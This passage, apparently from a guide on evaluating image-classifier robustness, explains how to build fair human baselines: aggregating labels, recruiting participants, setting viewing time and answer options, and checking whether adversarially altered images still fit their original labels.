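Luck distorts the best person's score in labelling tasks too. Suppose 100 people each label 20 images, and all have a true accuracy of 80%. The chance that at least one of them gets all 20 right is still about 69%. A tester who wants to use the best person as the baseline should test that person again on new images.

A majority vote on each image can be more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each answer a two-choice question correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. However, people often make the same mistake, and voting can't correct it. For example, all five of Shankar and colleagues' participants missed the same ten photographs.

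A majority vote also hides disagreement. For the snowy speed-limit sign, it gives "30" and leaves out the thirty-five drivers who read 80. Ying and colleagues object to majority votes for this reason and recommend comparing a model with the full spread of human answers. They also warn that people may disagree because either the input or the question is unclear. Only disagreement caused by unclear input is relevant to a robustness test, so the tester has to make sure that everyone understood the question.

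"At least one" is the most generous rule. If each person succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A puzzle that only one person in five can solve has an 89% chance of being solved by at least one person in a group of ten, and a 62% chance of being solved by two or more. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each of the original ARC puzzles to about ten online workers, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original test's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

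This rule suits ARC, where the test-taker must produce a whole grid that is almost impossible to guess, but it doesn't suit image labels. If 50 people choose at random among 16 labels, there is a 96% chance that someone picks the right one, even for a picture of pure noise. To show that an image is still readable, the tester needs a share of correct answers clearly above chance.

Testers should keep the individual answers and, where consent allows, publish them, because they can't be recovered from a summary. Anyone who has the answers can calculate all of these summaries.

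### Many people or many trials

Shankar and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from five people. Cowley and colleagues spread 10,000 completed trials over 134 crowd workers, with 50 of them completing each of 200 trials. Their participants learned to recognise artificial objects from either one or five examples.

With a few people and many trials, the tester can train each person thoroughly and get a precise score for each. This design is particularly good for comparing conditions, because the tester can compare each person's results across them. For example, person A scored about five points below person E on both halves of the ImageNet test, but each person's own score changed by less than a point between the halves.

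The design is much weaker for describing people in general. If we treat the five as a random sample of trained labellers, the 95% margin of error around their mean of 95.2% is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Labelling more photographs would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

Testing many people on a few trials each shows how a population answers and how divided it is over a particular image. Fatigue is less of a problem, but there is little time for training, so this design works best with categories that everyone knows. It also gives only a rough idea of any one person's ability. It is usually the better choice for judging single errors, since five people's answers can't distinguish an image that 60% of people get right from one that 80% get right.

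### Recruiting, screening and paying people

Recruiting participants online is cheap, but the tester can't see whether they are paying attention. Cowley and colleagues recommend accepting only workers who have completed a minimum number of earlier tasks with a good record. They also suggest asking about equipment, because a small screen can put someone at a disadvantage with blurry images. In their own study, they excluded anyone who had taken part in any of their laboratory's earlier tasks.

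About 10% of the trials were either attention checks, which show whether participants are following the task, or gold-standard trials, which have easy, clear answers. Half of the remaining trials were easy and half were hard, to keep participants challenged without discouraging them. Participants got about 95% of the easy trials right and about 71% of the hard ones. The high score on easy trials suggests that they were trying, so the lower score on hard trials probably reflects difficulty rather than carelessness.

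In a robustness test, the gold-standard trials should be unaltered pictures of familiar things. If the tester removes everyone who fails on heavily blurred images, the remaining participants will look more robust than people really are. The tester should also set the exclusion rule before seeing the results.

Practice should teach people the task without familiarising them with the test conditions. Shankar and colleagues trained their participants only on original ImageNet photographs, never on the replica, so they had no more experience of the shift than most of the models. People who practise on frosted images have an advantage over a model that never saw frost during training. ARC Prize let each person play an ARC-AGI-3 game only once because it wanted to measure how people handle something new rather than how well they remember it.

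With a small pilot, the tester can check whether the instructions make sense and measure how long the work takes, which helps in setting fair pay. Online platforms often pay per task, so Cowley and colleagues used pilot completion times to set pay at roughly $15 an hour. At that rate, the 180 hours of labelling in the ImageNet study would have cost about $2,700, not counting any training.

Testing in person costs more. For ARC-AGI-2, participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. The testing cost $17 per puzzle. The bonus encourages effort, but because session time is fixed, it also encourages people to skip hard puzzles, which could lower the average.

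### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Its three items on human baselines work just as well for robustness tests.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the tester recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
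| Results | Summary statistics for people | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences between the human and model tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated participants, and how long a typical question took |

Even detailed reports can omit human baselines. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports on leading models from spring 2025. The report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests.

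In one of those comparisons, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to find them all, so a difference in format can easily create or hide a human lead.

Cowley and colleagues would also report participants' experience with the task, how much their scores varied, and how difficult they found it. A robustness report should also give the rule for combining answers and the number of people excluded. It should state whether any participant helped set the correct labels and whether the tester dropped images that people got wrong.

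For the snowy sign, the tester might report that 108 licensed drivers took part online for $15 an hour, and that eight were excluded for failing checks on clear signs, under a rule set in advance. If the tester also gives the remaining 100 drivers' answers, readers can combine them by whichever rule suits their purpose.

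## Setting viewing time, answer options and instructions

The 100 drivers who judged the snowy speed-limit sign would probably have answered differently if they had seen the photograph for only a twentieth of a second, or if their only options had been 30 and 80. Conditions like these can reverse the judgment of a model's error, even when the image and the model stay the same.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects, such as a stretcher and a violin, both upright and in odd orientations. The 24 participants chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, and everyone later judged the same images without a time limit. The researchers also gave five image classifiers the same test.

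| Observer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The classifiers seem to handle rotated objects about as well as people who see each image for 40 milliseconds. They are more than 30 points behind people who have no time limit, and most of their errors are on images that those people find easy.

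Besides having no time limit, the untimed test showed the two names from the start and used images that participants had already seen once. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse hardly helped, but showing the names from the start may explain some of the rise from 88.4% to 98.9%. Neither difference affects the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another classifier, EfficientNet, had misclassified, which could put the five classifiers at a disadvantage. On the other rotated images, though, people still scored nearly 100%, and the best of the five classifiers scored 82%.

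### Why researchers show images so briefly

In a typical brief-display experiment, participants look at a cross in the middle of the screen. The image appears there for a fraction of a second, and then a burst of visual noise, called a mask, replaces it. The mask interrupts visual processing that would otherwise continue after the image disappears. Ollikka and colleagues report that Geirhos and colleagues used a 200-millisecond display with a mask in their 2021 comparison of people and networks on distorted images.

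One practical reason to use brief displays is that people with plenty of time name almost every ordinary picture correctly, so a small effect on their accuracy would be hard to detect. A short display makes the task harder, which makes small effects measurable.

Researchers also limit viewing time to make the comparison with the model closer. Many image classifiers are feed-forward, so information passes through their layers once, in one direction. In the brain, later stages of vision also send signals back to earlier ones, and people move their eyes around a picture. A brief display with a mask is meant to limit people to something close to a single pass. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that people take longer to recognise an object the further it is turned from upright, whereas a feed-forward network takes the same time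 for every image.

A 200-millisecond display prevents a second look, but it probably still allows some of the feedback that it is supposed to exclude. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that the brain processes an image mainly in one direction for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that feedback begins after that. Their participants gained almost 19 points on rotated objects when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds.

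A model may not need feedback for a task even if people do. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might be unnecessary for visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required it. Some newer models also did well on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that handles images and text, scored 97.7%, close to the score of people with no time limit.

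Brief displays can set too low a standard, because a deployed system often replaces someone who could have looked again. Without a time limit, Ollikka and colleagues' participants took about two seconds per image, which many jobs allow. A radiologist can study a scan for minutes, so an error that people make after a fifth of a second does little to excuse the same error in a model that reads scans. However, some tasks do depend on a glimpse, such as noticing a child who runs into the road. Testing with one photograph may also underestimate the system, because a car's camera records many frames as the car approaches a sign.

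### An attack that misleads people at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used a brief display to test whether adversarial examples affect people. They couldn't calculate gradients for a human brain, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on others.

Elsayed and colleagues chose three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They built each attack against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They added a layer in front of each network to blur the image increasingly towards its edges, much as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on details that people wouldn't see. They then altered each photograph in small steps to make the networks assign it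 to the other class in its pair. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the common 8/255. People could see the resulting pattern, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that someone with unlimited time would generally still give the original label.

The 38 participants saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, then ten masks for 20 milliseconds each. They then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons labeled, for instance, "cat" and "dog".

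The pattern might lead people to make more mistakes simply by making the photographs harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern upside down before adding it to its photograph. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. They tested both versions on two networks they had not used to build the attack. The original patterns fooled these networks 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition, while the flipped patterns changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

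People also made more errors with the original patterns. Elsayed and colleagues made 91 comparisons, one for each participant and pair of classes. Accuracy was lower with the original pattern than with the flipped one in 61 of them, and lower than on unaltered photographs in 69. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and estimates that the attack raised the average error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

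In a further condition, neither answer was correct. A participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to look like a dog to the networks. If the alteration had no effect on people, they would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted class more often than that for all three pairs of classes, so the alteration must have biased them towards it. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones, which suggests that the response deadline matters as well as the display time. Participants had no button for "aeroplane", so the results don't show that people mistake aeroplanes for dogs.

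### Smaller changes and longer viewing

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fooled people only when viewing time was short. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task online without a time limit, and participants made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. This gap of 4.6 points is within the range found with the brief display, although the experiments used different participants and only one covered all three pairs. The time limit may therefore explain less of the original result than it seemed to. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that the pattern added to the images is strong enough to partly hide features that people need. Later attacks on adversarially trained models have also misled people who had no time limit.

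Their main experiments used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might see an omelette altered towards "cat" next to the same omelette altered towards "truck", and have to choose which looked more like a cat.

People slightly favoured the version that the networks also favoured. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, they chose it on 52% of trials in this experiment, where chance was 50%. A network not used to build the attack chose it on 85.3%. People's choices also shifted when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted picture.

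This is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns. It doesn't show that people would join a model in calling an omelette a cat, because no participant had to believe that either picture showed a cat. People made relatively few errors even at 16/255 when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images. People can therefore be slightly sensitive to an attack and still name the object correctly, so a tester who wants to know whether they share a model's error has to ask them to name the object.

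### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes between competence, which is what someone or something knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do in a given situation. This distinction can help us judge whether conditions are fair. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

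Fairer conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone concludes that chimpanzees probably do lack the competence for language.

When comparing people and machines, Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues used both kinds of limit, restricting the networks with the blurring layer and the participants with the brief display. That makes sense for a study of whether people and networks process images in similar ways.

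A safety test is mostly about performance. If a car misreads a speed sign because its camera has low resolution, the cause may be superficial in Firestone's sense, but the car still drives at the wrong speed. The system also has to replace a person's ability to look twice, so preventing people from doing so would make the test less relevant.

The opposite mistake is to give human participants conditions that are too generous. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A driver has a few seconds to read a sign, so letting participants study a photograph of it for a minute would exaggerate how well drivers read signs on the road.

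### Asking people to guess the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) changed the instructions rather than the viewing time. They told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer for each image. Most of their eight experiments had about 200 online participants.

In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed participants 100 handwritten digits that Papernot and colleagues had altered to fool a classifier. Participants had to choose a digit other than the original. For example, if the classifier had labelled a 4 as "7", they could choose any digit except 4. Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants matched the classifier's answers more often than chance, and that agreement was above chance for 73% of the images.

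Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than those percentages suggest. The average participant matched the classifier on only 16% of the digits, where guessing would give about 11%. The 89% figure is the share of participants who agreed with the classifier more often than chance, including those who did so only narrowly.

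The same problem affects an experiment in which participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 abstract patterns. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants choosing at random would count as agreeing under that rule. Across the two experiments that used 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the images.

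The choice of attack also matters. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own noise images, people's choices agreed with the networks no more often than chance, either overall or on any single image.

The guessing experiments show that some altered images contain visible hints of the classifier's answer, but the ones using digits can't show that people would make the same error, because participants weren't allowed to give the correct answer. To judge whether the classifier's error is reasonable, a tester would have to offer all ten digits and ask which one the image shows.

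Zhou and Firestone asked a separate group "What is this?" about the abstract patterns. That group matched the machine 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people who guessed the machine's answer. But those patterns had no correct label, so both questions amounted to asking which label fitted best. A digit does have a correct label, so the two questions can have different answers. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction when they note that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one.

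Guessing is more useful for testing whether people can supervise a system, because someone who can predict a model's mistakes knows when to check its work. The digit results are not very encouraging, since the average participant was right only about one time in six, even after being told that the machine had made a surprising mistake.

### Answer options and "don't know"

In a forced-choice task, the answer options can change people's apparent agreement with a model as much as the images can. Zhou and Firestone used the same 48 abstract patterns with three sets of options, and Dujmović and colleagues used ten of those patterns with two other sets.

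The results need a correction for guessing before they can be compared. If p is the share of matching answers and c is the share expected by chance, the agreement beyond guessing is (p − c) / (1 − c).

| Options | Matched the machine | Chance | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
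| Machine's label and three random ones (ten images) | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Machine's label and three that fit the picture (ten images) | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

The correction doesn't make the results equal, because the options give participants information. One of the ten patterns contained a bright orange curve, and the machine classified it as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other labels are unrelated. Dujmović and colleagues instead used "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, which fit an orange curve about as well. Agreement across the ten images fell almost to chance.

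Offering only two options can also overstate how well people recognize an image. Suppose a husky is so blurred that participants can only tell that it is an animal. If the model answered "teapot" and the options are "husky" and "teapot", nearly everyone will choose correctly, and the model's answer will be a clear defect. But if the model answered "wolf", the same participants might have to guess between "husky" and "wolf". The tester should therefore use a fixed list that includes the original label, the model's answer and other classes that people could plausibly confuse with either.

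The model also has to choose from the same list as people. Ollikka and colleagues did this by comparing each classifier's scores for the two names offered and ignoring its other labels. People still had an advantage, because they could look at "stretcher" and "matchstick" and reconsider what they had seen, which the classifiers could not do. If the list uses broad classes such as "dog", the tester must combine the model's scores for all the breeds in that class.

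Most forced-choice tasks don't include a "don't know" option. Five of the 100 drivers couldn't read the snowy sign, and without that option they would have had to guess. If their guesses had split evenly, about 62 drivers would have answered 30 and 38 would have answered 80, and the results wouldn't have shown that anyone was unsure. A forced choice is reasonable when the model also has to give a label. When the system can slow down or hand control to a person, participants should also be able to decline to answer.

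If "don't know" is an option, cautious people will choose it more often than confident ones, even if both see equally well. One solution is to require an answer and then ask whether it was a guess. This keeps the accuracy scores comparable and still records who was unsure.

Models can also give answers outside the options. When Ollikka and colleagues tested models that answer in words, they counted any answer other than the two names as wrong but left out images for which a model returned no answer. Human participants had only two keys, so they couldn't give an invalid answer. Claude 3 Opus, another 2024 model, scored 45.8% on rotated objects, which is below chance, and invalid answers could be part of the reason. A tester should count refusals, invalid answers and wrong labels separately.

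### Image size, practice and feedback

How large an image looks depends on its width and the viewer's distance from it. Researchers combine the two into the visual angle, which is 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance)). In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, the photographs were 15.24 centimetres wide and participants sat 61 centimetres away, which gives a visual angle of 14.2 degrees.

The eye sees fine detail only in roughly the central five degrees. Someone looking at the middle of a 14-degree image for 63 milliseconds has no time to move their eyes, so they see most of it less sharply. If the image were only 5 centimetres wide, nearly all of it would fall within the sharp area, but its details would be much smaller. These differences can easily affect results for blur and noise, so the tester should keep the visual angle constant and report it.

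In online studies, participants' screens and viewing distances vary. Veerabadran and colleagues required a computer rather than a phone, and designed their attacks to keep working when the image was rotated, resized or shifted. Designing attacks this way is useful for testing whether they can affect people. For a human baseline, however, the tester should show people the same images the model received, even if those images are sensitive to resizing.

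Zhou and Firestone note that some perturbations are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Participants then see the original picture while the model receives an altered one, so their correct answers don't show whether people can recognize the altered image. To avoid this, the tester can save each altered image as an ordinary image file and give that file to both the model and the participants.

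People can also learn during a test. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants matched labels to images that looked like television static, and their agreement with the machine improved over eight trials. Feedback could speed up this learning. Participants who are told after each image whether they were right may learn to ignore the noise or spot the attack, in which case their later answers will no longer show how people respond to something unfamiliar.

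Feedback is more useful during practice, when it can help people understand the task. Testers should give none during the test unless people would also get it in the job the system is meant to do. They should also randomize the order of the images, so that practice and fatigue don't affect one condition more than another. Cowley and colleagues point out that an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely without tiring, so a long session without breaks disadvantages only the people.

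### Matching the conditions to the standard

The best rule is to give participants the time, information and choices that people would have under the chosen standard. Restricting them to what the model can do makes sense only when the study compares how people and models process images.

| Human standard | Viewing time | Answers | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average person's performance | Natural viewing for a claim about everyday ability; brief with a mask for a claim about first-pass vision | The same list for people and model | Name the object |
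| If a change does not affect people, it should not affect the model | As long as people would have in use, for both original and altered images | A list with the original label, the model's answer and likely confusions | Name the object, without guessing what a machine would say |
| The competent professional or the reasonable person | As long as the job allows, including a second look | "Can't tell" if someone doing the job could stop or ask for help | Take the care that the job requires |
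| What users accept | Enough time to study the image and the model's answer | A rating of how understandable the mistake is | Judge the model's answer |

Suppose a driver could first read the snowy sign from 50 metres away. At 60 km/h, the car covers that distance in three seconds. The tester could show the photograph for three seconds without a mask and offer every speed limit used on local roads as answers, along with "can't tell". A short video would be more realistic because the driver sees the sign better as the car approaches, but the model would need to receive the same video.

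If it isn't clear how much time people would have, the tester can run a short and a long version with separate groups. A model error that people avoid in both versions is a defect under either condition. If people avoid it only in the long version, the report should state both results and both viewing times.

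## Checking that an altered input still fits its original label

If an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, a model that answers "dog" is wrong by the original label but right about the picture. Before counting errors, the tester therefore has to check which altered images are valid, meaning that people still give them their original labels. Many testers skip this check and rely on the perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attack can change an image, to keep the labels correct.

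### Why a small budget doesn't protect the label

A budget limits how far the brightness values can move, but it doesn't control what the changes depict. Tramèr and colleagues show this with two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and the other with random noise too faint for people to see. Both versions are equally far from the original in L2 distance, a common measure equal to the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. Any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. A good classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple, so no single limit works for this photograph. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any collection with small objects, since hiding a small object takes only a small total change.

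Limiting the change to each pixel doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern that changed each pixel by at most 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, although random noise of the same strength looks meaningless to people.

They also prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place an image closer to others of its own class than to images of any other class, so anyone who had it could classify new images without error by finding the nearest labelled example. Without such a measure, the tester has to ask people what the altered images show.

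### Noticing a change and misreading the object

Some studies ask people only whether they can see that an image has changed. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people online. Each participant saw 50 images, consisting of ten bird photographs in their original form and after attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and judged whether each one had been altered. They almost always missed the weakest changes, but noticed the 4/255 attacks more than half the time and the 8/255 attacks more than 80% of the time.

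Redgrave and Czajka suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 may be too conspicuous for a truly successful attack, and that weaker attacks are more dangerous because a human operator won't spot them. Participants probably detected alterations more often than people would in practice, since they knew some images were altered and had seen examples beforehand.

No one in the survey had to say what the picture showed, so the results can't show whether the original labels still fit. Someone can notice a strange pattern over a bird and still recognize the bird. Anyone can see the snow on the speed-limit sign, but sixty of the 100 drivers still read it correctly. Conversely, if an attack turns a horse into a convincing dog, someone who never saw the original may call it a dog without suspecting that anything has changed.

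Where a change falls in an image also affects how noticeable it is. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. A standard attack often left visible patterns in smooth areas. When the researchers confined the changes to detailed areas, participants called the pairs identical much more often, even though the attack still aimed to make the model 99% certain of the wrong class.

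*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions a related criticism that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, alters images enough to make the attacks easy to detect. If people can still name the object in an altered image, the image is valid for a robustness test and the model's error counts, though easy detection may be a good reason to consider the attack unrealistic.

### An early check with handwritten digits

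In 2015, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them what altered images of handwritten digits showed. Participants first said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The first question let them reject an unreadable image instead of guessing.

The attack changed some pixels completely and left the rest alone, so the researchers measured its strength as the share of the 784 pixels it changed. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They were right about 90% of the time when the attack changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (about 112), but only 71% of the time when it changed more. A successful attack changed about 32 pixels on average, so most attacked digits were well below this threshold.

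Papernot and colleagues reasonably concluded from these results that the overwhelming majority of their attacked digits remained recognisable. But people made about five percentage points more errors on the mildly altered digits than on the unaltered ones. This hardly mattered in 2015, when the attack succeeded 97% of the time and nearly all of those errors were clearly due to the network. Checking validity matters more as models improve. If a better-defended network got 90% of the altered digits right and 5% were unreadable, the unreadable digits could account for half of its errors.

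An average also doesn't show which digits people misread. The tester needs several answers for each image to decide whether that image is still valid.

### Attacks on robust models change what people see

Attacks on adversarially trained models are much more likely to change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked four versions of the image classifier ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at different strengths. They then showed the attacked images to 119 people online, who chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab.

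Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With the same L2 budget of 30, after attacks on one of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed the attack at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget didn't have this effect.

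The 60% result is stronger evidence than the 90% result. Participants had to choose one of the nine animals, so some of the 90% may have guessed without recognizing any animal. Guessing can't explain why so many people chose the attack's target animal. Showing the images for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

A likely explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns. To change its answer, an attacker then has to alter the features it still uses, and people seem to use many of the same ones.

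A budget of 30 is fairly large. The images had 150,528 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1, so spreading the change evenly would move each value by about 20/255. Moving every value by the more common 8/255 would give an L2 distance of only about 12. The most effective network began to steer people's answers at a budget of about 9, but the most striking results came from much stronger attacks.

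People also needed about twice as much change as a second network of the same type to reach the same error rate. So at some budgets the model fails and most people don't, and its errors there are still defects.

As a model becomes more robust, attacks on it are more likely to produce images that no longer fit their labels, so checking images from attacks on an ordinary network doesn't show that the same budget is safe for testing a robust one.

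### How many images in a standard test are invalid

Bartoldson and colleagues measured this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 10,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Their best model classified 93.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, it classified 73.71% correctly and misclassified 2,629.

Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

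About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning most human raters made the same mistake as the model. These images often clearly showed an animal or object from the wrong class. The rest were "ambiguous", meaning people could not clearly recognise anything in them.

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the model got 7,371 right, so its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 images that the model had missed. To estimate a human score for the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get all of the other 7,371 images right:

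(7,371 + 1,675) ÷ 10,000 = 90.46%

| | All images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Model's correct answers | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Model's score | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person's correct answers on images the model missed | 1,675 of 2,629 | 1,574 of 1,902 |
| Estimated human score | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The invalid images explain only part of the model's poor score. More than 70% of its errors were on images that the raters could still recognise, and it remained 17 points behind the estimated human score after the correction.

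The model's 73.71% was a record in 2024. The RobustBench leaderboard is a better source for the current record than published comparisons, which often cover only some of the models. For example, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports scores of 27% to 64% at the same budget, so it can't have included this model at its published score.

### How far to trust the count of 727

Several features of the study could have made the count too low or too high.

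The rule for a valid image was lenient. Suppose an image looks equally like a cat and a dog, and all four raters choose between the two at random. The chance that at least two of them pick the original label is 11/16, or about 69%, so most images like this would count as valid even though nobody could tell which animal they showed. One confident rater could also make an image valid when all the others disagreed.

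GPT-4's answers made the rule even more lenient. If GPT-4 and one unsure person gave the original label, the image counted as valid, even if the other two people disagreed. But a wrong answer from GPT-4 couldn't make an image invalid if two people had recognised it. GPT-4 got only 44.12% of the images right, compared with about 64% for the average person, so it wasn't a good substitute for a fourth person.

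Some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Their accuracy on the clean versions was about 85% if that figure is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points, so they got more than one in ten wrong without any attack. The model had also misclassified 632 photographs before the attack, and these count among its 2,629 errors. The rule considered only answers to the attacked versions, so it couldn't separate images that the attack had spoiled from photographs that were already hard to recognise.

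Using three members of the research team is another weakness, because people who expect spoiled images may give up on a difficult one sooner. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, and they put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could check the results.

The human score of 90.46% needs even more caution. It assumes that people would recognise all 7,371 images that the model got right, but nobody looked at those images, and people would probably miss some. If people got 97% of them right, the human score would fall to about 88%. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound. They also point out that it doesn't show how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them, since these attacks targeted the model.

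In a separate analysis of how robustness improves with more computing power and training data, they predicted that models would level off at about 90%. They take the human result as support for that prediction. The agreement is interesting but fairly weak evidence, because the human result depends on three people and on answers that nobody collected.

Bartoldson and colleagues used raters' answers to decide which images to keep, then calculated the 96.46% human accuracy on those images from the same people's answers. Removing images that people get wrong raises their score. To avoid this, one group can decide which images are valid and a separate group can provide the human baseline.

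### When the class changes and the model doesn't notice

A model can also be too stable. If it still classifies a digit as "3" after the alteration has turned it into a 5, a test that uses the original label counts the error as a success.

Tramèr and colleagues created such images from handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found a similar-looking example of a different digit and shifted or rotated it slightly to line the two up. It then altered the original to look more like that example, within a fixed limit on how much the image could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor for each type of limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new label.

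| Largest change per pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Method | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so unclear handwriting can't explain these results. The large difference between the program and the person at 0.4 also shows that an automatic search can miss many ways to change a label, so the budget may be unsafe even if the search finds only a few.

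Tramèr and colleagues also tested a "certified" model, whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answers even when people no longer saw the original digits.

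Adversarial training can cause the same problem. If an attack turns a training image of a horse into one of a dog but the label stays the same, the network learns to call a dog a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs that this may happen in practice. One of their training attacks changed an image of a horse so that people could see it as either a horse or a dog.

In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often about digits whose class had changed. Every defended network did worse on these digits than an ordinary one. Randomly shifting and rotating the training digits helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

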